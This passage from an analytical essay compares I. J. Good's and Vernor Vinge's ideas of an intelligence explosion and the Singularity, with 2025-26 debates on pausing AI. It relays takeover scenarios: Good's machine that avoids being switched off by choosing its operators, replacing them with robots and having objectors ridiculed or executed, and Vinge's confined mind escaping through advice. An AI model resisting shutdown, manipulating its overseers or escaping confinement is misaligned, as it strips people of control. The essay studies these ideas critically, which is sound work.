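But most of these cases are a poor test of Vinge's premise, because a country that lacks a vaccine or the ability to clone sheep does not fall under foreign rule as a result. Weapons are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. States have kept nuclear weapons from spreading to most countries, but only after several had built them. Another of Grace's examples is the physicists who withheld their nuclear research from publication during the Second World War. They did so to keep it from Germany, so their aim was to win a race rather than to stop it.

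Her best example is the genetic enhancement of people. It could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without a treaty to stop them. China imprisoned one of its scientists for editing the genes of babies. But the benefits of enhanced children would take decades to arrive, whereas a company can profit from a better AI system in the month it comes out.

Delaying the Singularity is also very different from preventing it. Vinge wrote that it will happen, so a ban that lasts 30 years would not refute him. If restraint had a constant 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, and it would eventually fail. Grace thinks people too often conclude that delay is worthless because it cannot last forever. On the same figures, restraint would last 50 years on average, which is long enough to learn a great deal about controlling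 machines.

Even Vinge had reasons to value a delay. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours. One example he gave of a hard takeoff was "the chaotic climax of a military arms race". In 1993, right after calling the Singularity inevitable, he added that people initiate it and can still set its initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche.

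Several of Grace's colleagues doubted that slowing AI down would help. She summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that activists would mostly slow down the United States and its more careful companies, leaving AI development to reckless competitors. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that regulation would fail because voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that trying to regulate AI would turn its researchers against people who worry about safety. Grace answers Byrnes by pointing to the medical cases, where regulators have held up that kind of research. To the argument about foreign rivals, she replies that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China can propose that both countries slow down.

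Her answer to Alexander works better in the second game than in the first. If the machine is uncontrollable, China loses nothing by making the offer and could keep its side of the bargain. If it is a useful weapon, both governments have a reason to sign and then cheat. Grace also mentions, but does not settle, the objection that fast progress now may make later progress smoother. A pause in training new models could make later progress less smooth if companies keep buying chips during it, because the first model after the pause might then be a very large jump.

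### Bans and pauses since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a letter calling for a six-month halt in AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatories. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". It uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Good's definition. The prohibition would make something like Good's docility condition a requirement that builders must meet first.

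The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, said the proposal was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. But the signatories do not say who would enforce the prohibition or what would happen to a country that ignored it, which are the questions Vinge's premise raises.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since the 95% must include people with no opinion or only mild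 doubts. Still, the poll counts against the idea that public enthusiasm makes the machine unstoppable. But Vinge's argument never relied on enthusiasm, and is meant to hold even when everybody is afraid.

The companies themselves changed their position in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. Within nine hours on a single Saturday, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who ranked possible international agreements by difficulty:

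- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves;
- a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. This answers the competition premise well, because each state sacrifices less and so has less to gain by cheating. The limit would not prevent the Singularity, but if it worked, it would produce something like Vinge's soft takeoff. Sam Altman of OpenAI likewise said that pacing does not mean stopping.

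These endorsements are weaker evidence against Vinge than they look. Players in both of the games above would welcome an agreement that bound everyone, since both prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. The games differ in whether a player keeps its word when it could gain by breaking it, and the companies have so far had little chance to show whether they would. Their proposals depend on cooperation with one another and, to some extent, on governments. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market flotations, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Sandra Wachter, who studies the regulation of technology at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few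 powerful laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everyone.

Politicians were divided too. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that American lawmakers introduced a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Vinge thought that a ban in one country would let someone else build superintelligence first. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that in the same week Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that people must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

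Two days after Aguirre wrote, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) considered AI a shared risk but expected the two countries to keep competing. By mid-November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing a channel through which either country could promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Such a channel could limit the damage from an accident, but it would not let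 either country check whether the other was still building, which is what each most needs to know in the second game.

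## What "the end of the human era" means

Good called the machine the last invention people "need ever make", meaning that people could stop inventing once they had it. Someone who owns a calculator never needs to do long division again, but still decides what to calculate. Similarly, people could tell Good's machine which inventions they wanted, and could go on inventing as a hobby.

Vinge wrote in his abstract that the human era would end shortly after people acquired the means to create superhuman intelligence. He meant that people would no longer lead events. This differs from Good's "last invention", after which people would no longer need to invent, and either change could come without the other. The owner of a firm who hires a brilliant engineer can stop inventing and keep control of the firm. If a machine seized power but was poor at chemistry, people would no longer be in charge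 but would still have drugs to invent.

Unlike a calculator, Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including drafting laws and choosing which inventions to pursue. If people stop inventing because the machine does it better, they have the same reason to stop governing. They would stay in charge only if they kept some decisions for themselves, even ones the machine would make better.

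### Four readings of the phrase

Vinge never defines the human era, and his phrase allows at least four readings.

| Reading | Could it happen alone? | Vinge in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of events | Yes. Machines could govern by fixed, published rules while people lived much as before | Expects it |
| People can no longer predict events | Yes. A machine could obey every order and still surprise everyone with its inventions | Expects it |
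| People turn into something else | Yes. People could enhance themselves slowly and stay in charge | The best outcome he can imagine |
| People die out | No. Extinction would end control and prediction too | "One possibility" |

"The end of the human era" cannot simply mean extinction, because Vinge subtitled his paper "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In the abstract, he asks whether people can guide events so as to survive. But in 1998 he listed the destruction of humanity among the side effects that his idea of the Singularity unfortunately did not rule out.

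Loss of leadership fits the phrase best. Vinge says that humankind would pass from centre stage, although he adds that this is not the whole problem. The physicist Michael Nielsen objected in 1998 that a superhuman mind would push people aside only if it wanted what they have. He was writing in a symposium on Vinge's idea, organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Good was invited but did not comment.

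Nielsen pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Vinge found the comparison with bacteria especially interesting and agreed that people and superhumans might share territory. The most powerful minds might even prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind on Earth, and that even these could be powerful enough to be a problem for people.

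### Why the models would fail

Vinge saw the problem of prediction in his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set superhuman civilisations millions of years away. By 1993, he thought, even a story about an interplanetary society might have to take place after superhuman minds had arrived. This is weak evidence about the future, because a novelist needs characters readers can understand, and a historian of the same events might not need them.

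Von Neumann's earlier "singularity" did not require such minds. In a 1958 tribute to him, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". That could happen without anyone becoming unable to understand events. A medieval farmer's way of life could not continue in a modern city, but the people who live there understand the city fairly well. Vinge wanted to describe a future that the humans living in it would not understand, which required strong superhumanity.

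Vinge uses the example of a dog to show why speed alone is not enough. At a million times normal speed, a dog's mind would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, but it would still be a dog's mind, only with more experience. He allows that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the mind before speeding it up, and only strong superhumanity involves something like that rewiring.

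A person could in principle follow every step that a weakly superhuman mind took, given enough time. A strongly superhuman mind might act for reasons that no person could follow in any amount of time. The argument for unpredictability then seems to go like this:

1. To predict what a mind will do, people must be able to grasp its reasons and the options open to it.
2. People cannot grasp the reasons or options of a strongly superhuman mind.
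3. After the Singularity, such minds will drive events.
4. So people will be unable to predict events.

Step 1 requires too much. Yudkowsky illustrated this in a 2007 post for MIRI with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as it does. A spectator who barely knows the rules, guessing at random among 30 legal moves, would be right only about one time in 30, but could still predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur because they know its goal.

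Bostrom argued similarly at the symposium that people will create the superintelligence, or perhaps become it, so they should be able to influence its values, which will largely determine what the world looks like. He conceded that a serious mistake could give it values that nobody intended. On this view, the era would be far more predictable if Good's docility condition held, because people would know what the machine was for. Part of Vinge's case for unpredictability therefore depends on his belief that the machine would not serve anyone.

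Hanson disputed step 2. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that a goldfish fails because it seems incapable of any abstract thought. He argued that people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so they could understand much about a mind far more capable than their own. The same objection applies to the dog example.

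It works less well against a mind that is both better and faster. A person might need thousands of years to follow what such a mind had thought in a day, so the explanation would come too late to be of much use for prediction.

Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion after the symposium, suggested that people might not need to understand superhumans to predict their behaviour well enough for some purposes. Butterflies do not understand people, but they escape some collectors by avoiding large animals. People might similarly learn a few useful rules about superhumans, though these could leave them exposed to other dangers, just as avoiding large animals does not protect butterflies from insecticide.

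In his replies, Vinge weakened his claim, saying that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and might simply have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by vast unconscious processing. People could then talk to it much as they talk to one another, even if neither side could explain where its best ideas came from.

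Hanson said Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge still liked to use the word for some reason. This milder reading also fits Vinge's explanation of his metaphor. He explained that physicists speak of a singularity when a simple model stops working and they need "some more complicated description". In this sense, a singularity means that people need a better model, not that prediction is impossible.

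### The event horizon and the intelligence explosion

Bostrom complained in 1998 that people used "singularity" to mean at least three things: very rapid progress, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge replied that rapid progress was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Nine years later, Yudkowsky sorted believers in the singularity into schools and put Vinge and Good in different ones.

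He put Vinge in the "event horizon" school, named after the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The school's core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from the past, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. He put Good and himself in the "intelligence explosion" school. Its core claim is that intelligence can be used to increase intelligence, and its strong claim is that this process will surge to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. A third school, "accelerating change", includes Kurzweil and expects technology to advance along smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts.

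According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Someone who predicts that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves at great speed cannot consistently claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable.

Vinge fits all three schools better than any one of them. He took his dates from the steady trend in hardware, and he accepted Good's explosion. He avoids one conflict by extrapolating the trend only as far as the Singularity. But in 1993 he also wrote that the Singularity would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and that the machine would not be a tool. Those are forecasts about what lies beyond the Singularity, so they are compatible only with the milder claim about understanding.

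MIRI's post gives Vinge's thesis as the original meaning of "singularity", but the word's meaning has since moved closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats the two as the same thing. Someone using his definition could accept the Singularity and still reject nearly everything Vinge meant by it.

### From extinction to succession

When Vinge asks how bad the post-human era could be, he first mentions physical extinction, but adds that it may not be the scariest possibility.

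Vinge expects a world run by superhuman minds to have plenty of jobs for something about as capable as a person. He imagines self-aware programs running autonomous devices or doing background chores within a larger mind. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a "dedication" to one thing that would put them in a mental hospital today. He suggests that these might be the closest things to human beings in the new world.

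Vinge does not explain why this could be worse than extinction. One possible reason comes from Good's 1970 scale of utilities, which ranks a world of miserable minds below a world with no conscious minds. But Vinge does not say that the minds used as components would be miserable, and a mind designed to love signal processing might be content. He seems more troubled by how little of a person would remain.

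The scenario also assumes that human-level skill brings self-awareness. If Searle was right that programs understand nothing, the components would be ordinary tools and wouldn't warrant pity.

Near the end of his paper, Vinge describes his best outcomes and hopes that people who choose not to change would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". The word "appearance" is unsettling. Because the machines would do whatever people asked, people would think that Good's docility condition held. They would discover their mistake only if they asked for something the machines refused to give, and clever machines could steer them away from asking.

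Those who did change would be humanity's successors, and Vinge hoped that knowing their origins would soften whatever injustice occurred. They would live very long lives, but a mind of fixed capacity would eventually repeat itself, and he thought that after a few thousand years it would look more like a tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely, a mind would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow feeling it could then have with the person it used to be.

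Even slow growth would create this problem. A mind that grew 1% a year would be about 21,000 times its original size after a thousand years. Even if it had kept every memory of its first century, those memories would be a tiny part of it. For such a person, living for ever would mean ceasing to be human. In this version, the human era ends without anyone dying or anyone else taking over.

### Intelligence amplification and the lost hope of safety

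The outcome depends partly on how the superhuman mind arises. Of Vinge's four routes, only the "awake" computer could produce a mind that doesn't need humans as part of it. All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware.

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was already under way in 1993. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted interfaces that did not tie people to one spot, which mobile phones have since provided, and programs that users could guide as well as consult. He also wanted tools that would make a team more effective than its individual members, but warned that in politics these would only strengthen whoever made the rules.

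His more ambitious proposals involved the nervous system. A brain link carrying 100 bits a second, or about a dozen typed characters, would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but engineers would have to place its electrodes very precisely, and adding a new channel without losing the old ones would be far harder. He therefore suggested putting the electrodes into animal embryos, so that the brain could develop around them.

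Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer because people would take part in it, but several things changed his mind. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Enhanced people would also keep their competitive instincts and have much more power to act on them. Linking everyone through the internet would avoid creating an elite, but he acknowledged that people could also see it as a nightmare if the network woke up along with all mankind.

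These are good reasons to doubt that amplification is safe, but they do not show that it is as dangerous as artificial intelligence. An enhanced elite would at least begin with human aims. The human era might still end for everyone else much as it would under a machine, because the elite would make the decisions for reasons other people could not follow. It would also end for the elite, because they would no longer be human.

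Amplification may also be only a stage. Vinge's proposal for chess was put into practice in the late 1990s, when players began to compete with help from computers. For some years such teams could beat programs that played alone, but the programs then became so strong that a human partner added very little. If other work follows the same pattern, people will stay involved only until their help no longer improves the machines' results.

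Vinge seems to have lost some confidence in amplification, which he had called much the easier route in 1993. In the email discussion of September 1998, he ranked several scenarios, while joking that betting on them was foolish. He put a very fast takeoff among many small, distributed processors first. His second was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software. Amplification tied for third.

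### Judging an era that nobody can predict

Vinge asks how bad the post-human era could be and answers "pretty bad", which seems strange if people cannot know what it will be like. His answer is partly defensible because he asks only how bad it *could* be. Someone who doesn't know what is in a bottle can reasonably say that drinking from it could be fatal. Vinge also says that the era could be wonderful, and the same ignorance allows him to say so. But it gives him no grounds for thinking either outcome likely.

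Vinge needs evidence to say how likely an outcome is, and his only evidence is analogy, mainly with how people treat animals such as rabbits. An analogy good enough to support fear is also a kind of prediction, so he can't use it if superhumans are too strange for any prediction.

Complete unpredictability would also defeat the purpose of his paper. Bostrom observed that people who believed in it would have no reason to try to bring about a good Singularity. Let A and B be two things that people could do beforehand. Choosing between them for the sake of survival makes sense only if

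P(people survive | A) ≠ P(people survive | B)

and somebody has some idea which is larger. Vinge's comparison with an avalanche implies that the two probabilities can differ, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear. By 1998 he was saying so fairly directly. When Hanson complained that "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about what comes afterwards, Vinge answered that speculating about superhumans was fun, and that in a slow transition it would be "a matter of life and death".

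Vinge ended by saying that the new era would not fit the "classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. Many ordinary moral ideas make the same assumption. It is unclear whom a court should punish if two minds merge after one of them has committed a murder, or how many votes a mind should have if it makes a thousand copies of itself before an election.

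Some judgements are still possible despite these puzzles. Killing everyone now alive would be bad by any standard people have, and it would involve no merged minds. So the frame works for extinction, but it begins to fail in the outcomes Vinge hoped for. He says his best future fits many of humanity's happiest dreams from one angle, but looks a lot like his worst case from another. Both contain minds that share and exchange their parts. People can already ask whether a part can refuse to join, or can leave, and presumably much depends on the answers.

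### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge thought some kind of ethics would survive, and he saw a first glimpse of it in a principle he credited to Good. He paraphrased this "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." For people awaiting a superior mind, the inferiors would include animals and perhaps simpler machines.

No text by Good supports attributing the Meta-Golden Rule to him. In his notes, Vinge says he clearly remembers hearing about the rule in the 1960s but cannot find its source, and he asks for help. He lists it separately from Good's 1965 paper, which he had quoted at length, so he evidently had not found it there. Readers on the internet directed him to work by the lawyer Andrew Haley and the engineer G. Harry Stine on "metalaw", a proposed ethics for dealings with extraterrestrials. Haley's main principle was that people should treat other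 beings as those beings wish to be treated. This differs from the Meta-Golden Rule because it does not rank anyone above anyone else. The version of Vinge's text without the abstract omits the Meta-Golden Rule.

The Roman philosopher Seneca gave almost exactly the same rule in the first century, in his 47th letter to Lucilius, as a summary of his advice on how to treat slaves. That context is fitting, since the paper imagines a superhuman "willing slave". Good may have taken the rule from Seneca or thought of it independently.

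Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends did not believe it. He found it hard to explain what anyone gains by following it. Kindness between equals can benefit the giver because an equal can return it, but an inferior often cannot, and a superior has no need to reward a person for being kind to a rabbit. Vinge suggested that if people could follow the rule anyway, that might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in the universe.

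An invented example illustrates his suggestion. Suppose that a species loses 1 point by being kind to its inferiors and gains 100 if its superiors are kind to it. If the two are unrelated, being kind is a loss of 1. But if species that treat their inferiors well are 2 percentage points more likely to meet kind superiors, because intelligent minds tend to reason alike, then kindness goes along with an expected gain of 2 points, which outweighs the loss of 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to be kind, since a person's kindness to a rabbit does not cause a superior to be kind to that person.

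The self-improvement loop gives a more direct reason. A machine that designs its own successor will soon be the inferior one. If it wants to be treated well, it can build the rule into the successor, and people would benefit if the rule covered all inferiors. But the machine could just as easily write a rule that protected only itself.

### What the phrases mean in 2026

Sam Altman used Vinge's vocabulary for a much calmer prediction in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He dated the next steps, such as systems that can find novel insights in 2026, and expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge would hardly have considered a future that someone could describe this way to be past the Singularity. Altman's word "gentle" describes how the change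 feels to people living through it, as one wonder after another becomes routine.

In November 2026 AI companies disagreed about whether people should voluntarily give up their leadership. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view used the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once cars drive more safely than they do. Critics replied that this reasoning was a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI.

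Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the description of his views the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he argued AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

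Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The difference between Good's "last invention" and Vinge's "end of the human era" is similar. If a machine designed every drug but people still decided which diseases mattered most and who paid for treatment, much of what Good meant would have come true. If the machine made those decisions too, the human era would have ended in Vinge's sense.

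Some of the other statements reported that month match other parts of Vinge's paper. Elon Musk repeated his view that superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors", which is a version of the outcome in which those left behind are treated kindly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari feared that within five to twenty years nobody would still understand finance, politics or science. His fear fits the reading about prediction, which doesn't require a machine that wants power or refuses an order.

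Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car or drug, but harder to apply to a long series of decisions. Mills quotes him as saying in a February interview that people will really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and governments make many such decisions. If society handed over 5% of its remaining decisions each year, always because the machine had the better record, then after 45 years people would be making about a tenth of the decisions they make now. Vinge thought that people would lose their leadership because the machine would not be their tool, but on this path they could lose it even if the machine stayed perfectly docile.

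## How far apart Good and Vinge were

Vinge wrote that Good "does not pursue" the most disturbing consequences of the runaway, which is true of the one paper Vinge was discussing. In it, Good admitted that the machine's value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant. He also expected people to fear, respect and perhaps even love such machines. He gave each of these thoughts a sentence at most. But Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines for nearly forty years, and he pursued the consequences a good deal further elsewhere.

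### Vinge's quotation

Vinge quotes four sentences by Good. He starts with the definition of the machine, so he leaves out the claim that human survival depends on building it. He puts an ellipsis after the docility condition, and the next sentence he quotes comes from Good's conclusions, near the end of a paper of almost sixty pages.

The first words Vinge omits from his quotation of Good are a compliment to science fiction, which Vinge himself wrote. Good found it curious that people so seldom mentioned the last invention outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. flyingpenguin quotes both remarks. Vinge probably cut them for length, since he goes on to suggest that science fiction writers were the first to feel the idea's effect.

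The cut at the end of the quotation matters more. Vinge puts a full stop after "the last invention that man need make", where Good had only a comma. Good went on to give his reason, the intelligence explosion, and then wrote, "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." That is the closest the 1965 paper comes to Vinge's claim that existing models of the future will fail. It is not very close, because Good gave no argument for the word "unimaginable" and was quite willing to guess at the machine's design and price. Still, a reader who had seen the sentence would have wondered how Good's unimaginable future differed from the "opaque wall" that Vinge described shortly afterwards.

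The quotation therefore makes the two men seem further apart than they were in one way and closer in another. Without "unimaginable", Good seems less aware that the future might be beyond prediction. Without the sentence about survival, he seems more cautious than he was, and Vinge's paper leaves out the sharpest disagreement between the two papers. Nothing suggests that Vinge meant to mislead anyone. He marked the place where he joined the passages, and he kept the docility condition, which many later writers dropped. A reworded version of Vinge's essay has the same cuts.

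### Good in 1959 and 1962

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. He based the text on a lecture he gave for IBM in December 1958. IBM printed it in June 1959, and by then Good was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service in Britain.

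In this version, people hand over every problem in science and technology to machines and no longer have to work. Whether that led to Utopia or extermination would depend on "how the problem is handled by the machines". People make only one decision, which is what aim to give the machines, and they must make it beforehand. Vinge's comparison with an avalanche has much the same structure, since people can choose only the first push.

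Good does not suggest in this passage that people need the machine to survive, nor does he in the passages from 1962, 1970 and 1982 that Barrat and lukeprog quote. The famous opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which does make that claim, may have been the exception in his thinking.

The idea of machines in charge wasn't new to Good in 1959 either. He had talked about intelligent machines with Turing at Bletchley Park, and Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. lukeprog, who quotes that remark, compiled his timeline partly to show that such ideas grew gradually as people passed them on.

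In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates* and contributed a chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence. According to the passage that Barrat quotes, he expected the machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, which they would have to do because they would also cause problems. With disease gone there would be too many people, and efficient robots designed by the main machines would leave many of them unemployed. Good treated this unemployment as a problem that the machines could help to solve. Vinge also expected unemployment, and thought in 1993 that it had already begun as machines took over higher and higher levels of work, but he treated it as a symptom of the approaching Singularity.

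### Good on switching the machine off

Good described the danger most fully in 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He argued that even if the chance of having one soon was small, its effects, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to discuss them.

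This is an argument from expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. About 3.7 billion people were alive in 1970. A one in a thousand chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 3.7 million lives, which would justify a good deal of discussion. Good wanted somebody to start an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. No such association existed by then, and MIRI, one of the first organisations devoted to the problem, was founded in 2000.

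Some people had proposed to control the machine by being ready to cut off its power. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good explains why this might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. If anyone objected, it could have them ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the workers who smashed textile machinery, and later imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, if they can, as they should with politicians.

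Vinge's argument against confinement, published 23 years later, relies on the same weakness. His imprisoned mind escapes by giving its keepers "helpful advice", and Good's machine takes over by making recommendations that its owners accept. Good's version is in some ways stronger. It requires only a machine whose advice on staffing seems sensible, whereas Vinge assumes a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. Good's machine is never confined, and its owners could stop the process at any of the early stages if they understood where it was leading.

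In the same paper, Good raises the possibility that machines take over and people become "redundant and ultimately extinct". He does so in his passage about the "zombie world" and gives no probability for it. Together with the passage about the power supply, this covers the consequences Vinge accused him of not pursuing, that the machine would not be anyone's tool and that humans might die out.

Vinge seems not to have known this. His list of sources has two entries for Good, one for the 1965 paper and one for the Meta-Golden Rule, whose source he could not trace. He was not alone in missing the 1970 paper. It attracted some attention at the time because Good had let slip details of his secret wartime work with Turing, but nobody seems to have cited its discussion of ultraintelligent machines until 2012.

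### Lukasiewicz and the machine as philosopher

Four years after Good's warning, Lukasiewicz expressed both the hope of survival and the fear of a takeover in one sentence of *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974). The title is evidently a play on Good's "intelligence explosion".

lukeprog also quotes the sentence that follows. Lukasiewicz doubted that "a merely intelligent man" could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible. That is close to Vinge's argument about prediction, nineteen years early and without the word "Singularity". Lukasiewicz combined it with Good's hope of rescue and saw no need to choose between them. He could do so consistently because he only claimed that each outcome was possible. Good's "depends" and Vinge's "will be ended" are much harder to reconcile.

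Good did not become steadily gloomier. In 1982 he considered how to design an ethical machine when philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years. He suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems, an approach he said "cannot be ruled out".

The suggestion repeats the pattern of the docility condition, but is riskier. In 1965 Good wanted the machine to tell people how to control it, and in 1982 he wanted it to tell them what a good machine would be like. People can sometimes test advice about control on a weaker machine, but no experiment shows whether an ethical theory is correct. If the machine's aims were bad, it could offer a theory that justified them. Good's cautious wording suggests he saw some of this. Twelve years earlier he had imagined machines that execute their opponents, yet he was still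 prepared to build the machine before knowing what it ought to value.

### The note of 1998

Good's last known statement on the subject is in a biography of himself that he wrote in the third person. The IEEE Computer Society had asked him for it in 1998, when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but it survives because his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, kept a copy. She later gave the copy to Barrat, who published the passage in 2013.

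In it, Good recalls the sentence about survival that he wrote "during the Cold War" and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". He ends by repeating his old line that man will probably build the deus ex machina in his own image, though the machine no longer sounds like a rescuer.

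Everything known about the note comes through Barrat, who was writing a book about the dangers of AI and was glad to find it. The biography was also playful in tone, so Good may not have meant every word literally. But before she found the document, Pendleton had told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, so the joke about lemmings is not the only evidence that he did. When Virginia Tech reissued the introduction to Good's paper as a technical report in 2005, it kept the word "survival", but this is little evidence of his opinions because reprints normally keep the original words.

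Good's reference to the Cold War slightly supports the view that he had nuclear war in mind in 1965. He places the sentence in that period as though that helped explain it, but he still does not name the danger.

Good's original sentence made building the machine early necessary for survival, so the corrected sentence, taken literally, makes it necessary for extinction. People would then be safe if they did not build the machine, or perhaps if they built it late. But Good also thought competition would stop them from holding back, so his new sentence was a prediction rather than a warning they could act on.

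This brings Good very near to Vinge's position of 1993, and in one respect past it:

- He gives up the rescue premise, which Vinge had omitted.
- He expects the machines to take over, so he no longer relies on their being docile.
- He accepts the competition premise, but only for countries. Vinge also counted firms, and even artists.
- He suspects that people will become extinct, which Vinge had called "one possibility".

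Vinge also thought people could still influence how the Singularity began, and he spent much of his paper on ways to do so. In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good offers no such advice, and he doesn't describe the future as unknowable or mention people merging with computers. He had adopted Vinge's reasons for fear but not his idea of what might follow the Singularity.

### Had Good read Vinge?

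No evidence shows that he had. The passage in Barrat does not mention Vinge, and the resemblance between their arguments proves little, because in 1966 Cade and *Colossus* had both described a race between nations.

Hanson invited Good to the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea. If the invitation reached him, Good had at least heard of Vinge's thesis around the time he wrote the note. He might then have read the 1993 paper, or he might have put the invitation aside. It is also unclear whether the invitation came before or after the biography.

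Good certainly influenced Vinge. Vinge had read Good's 1965 paper, and although he was correcting Good, he credited him with the Meta-Golden Rule. By Vinge's own account, then, even the most hopeful part of his paper owes something to Good.

### Vinge's later views

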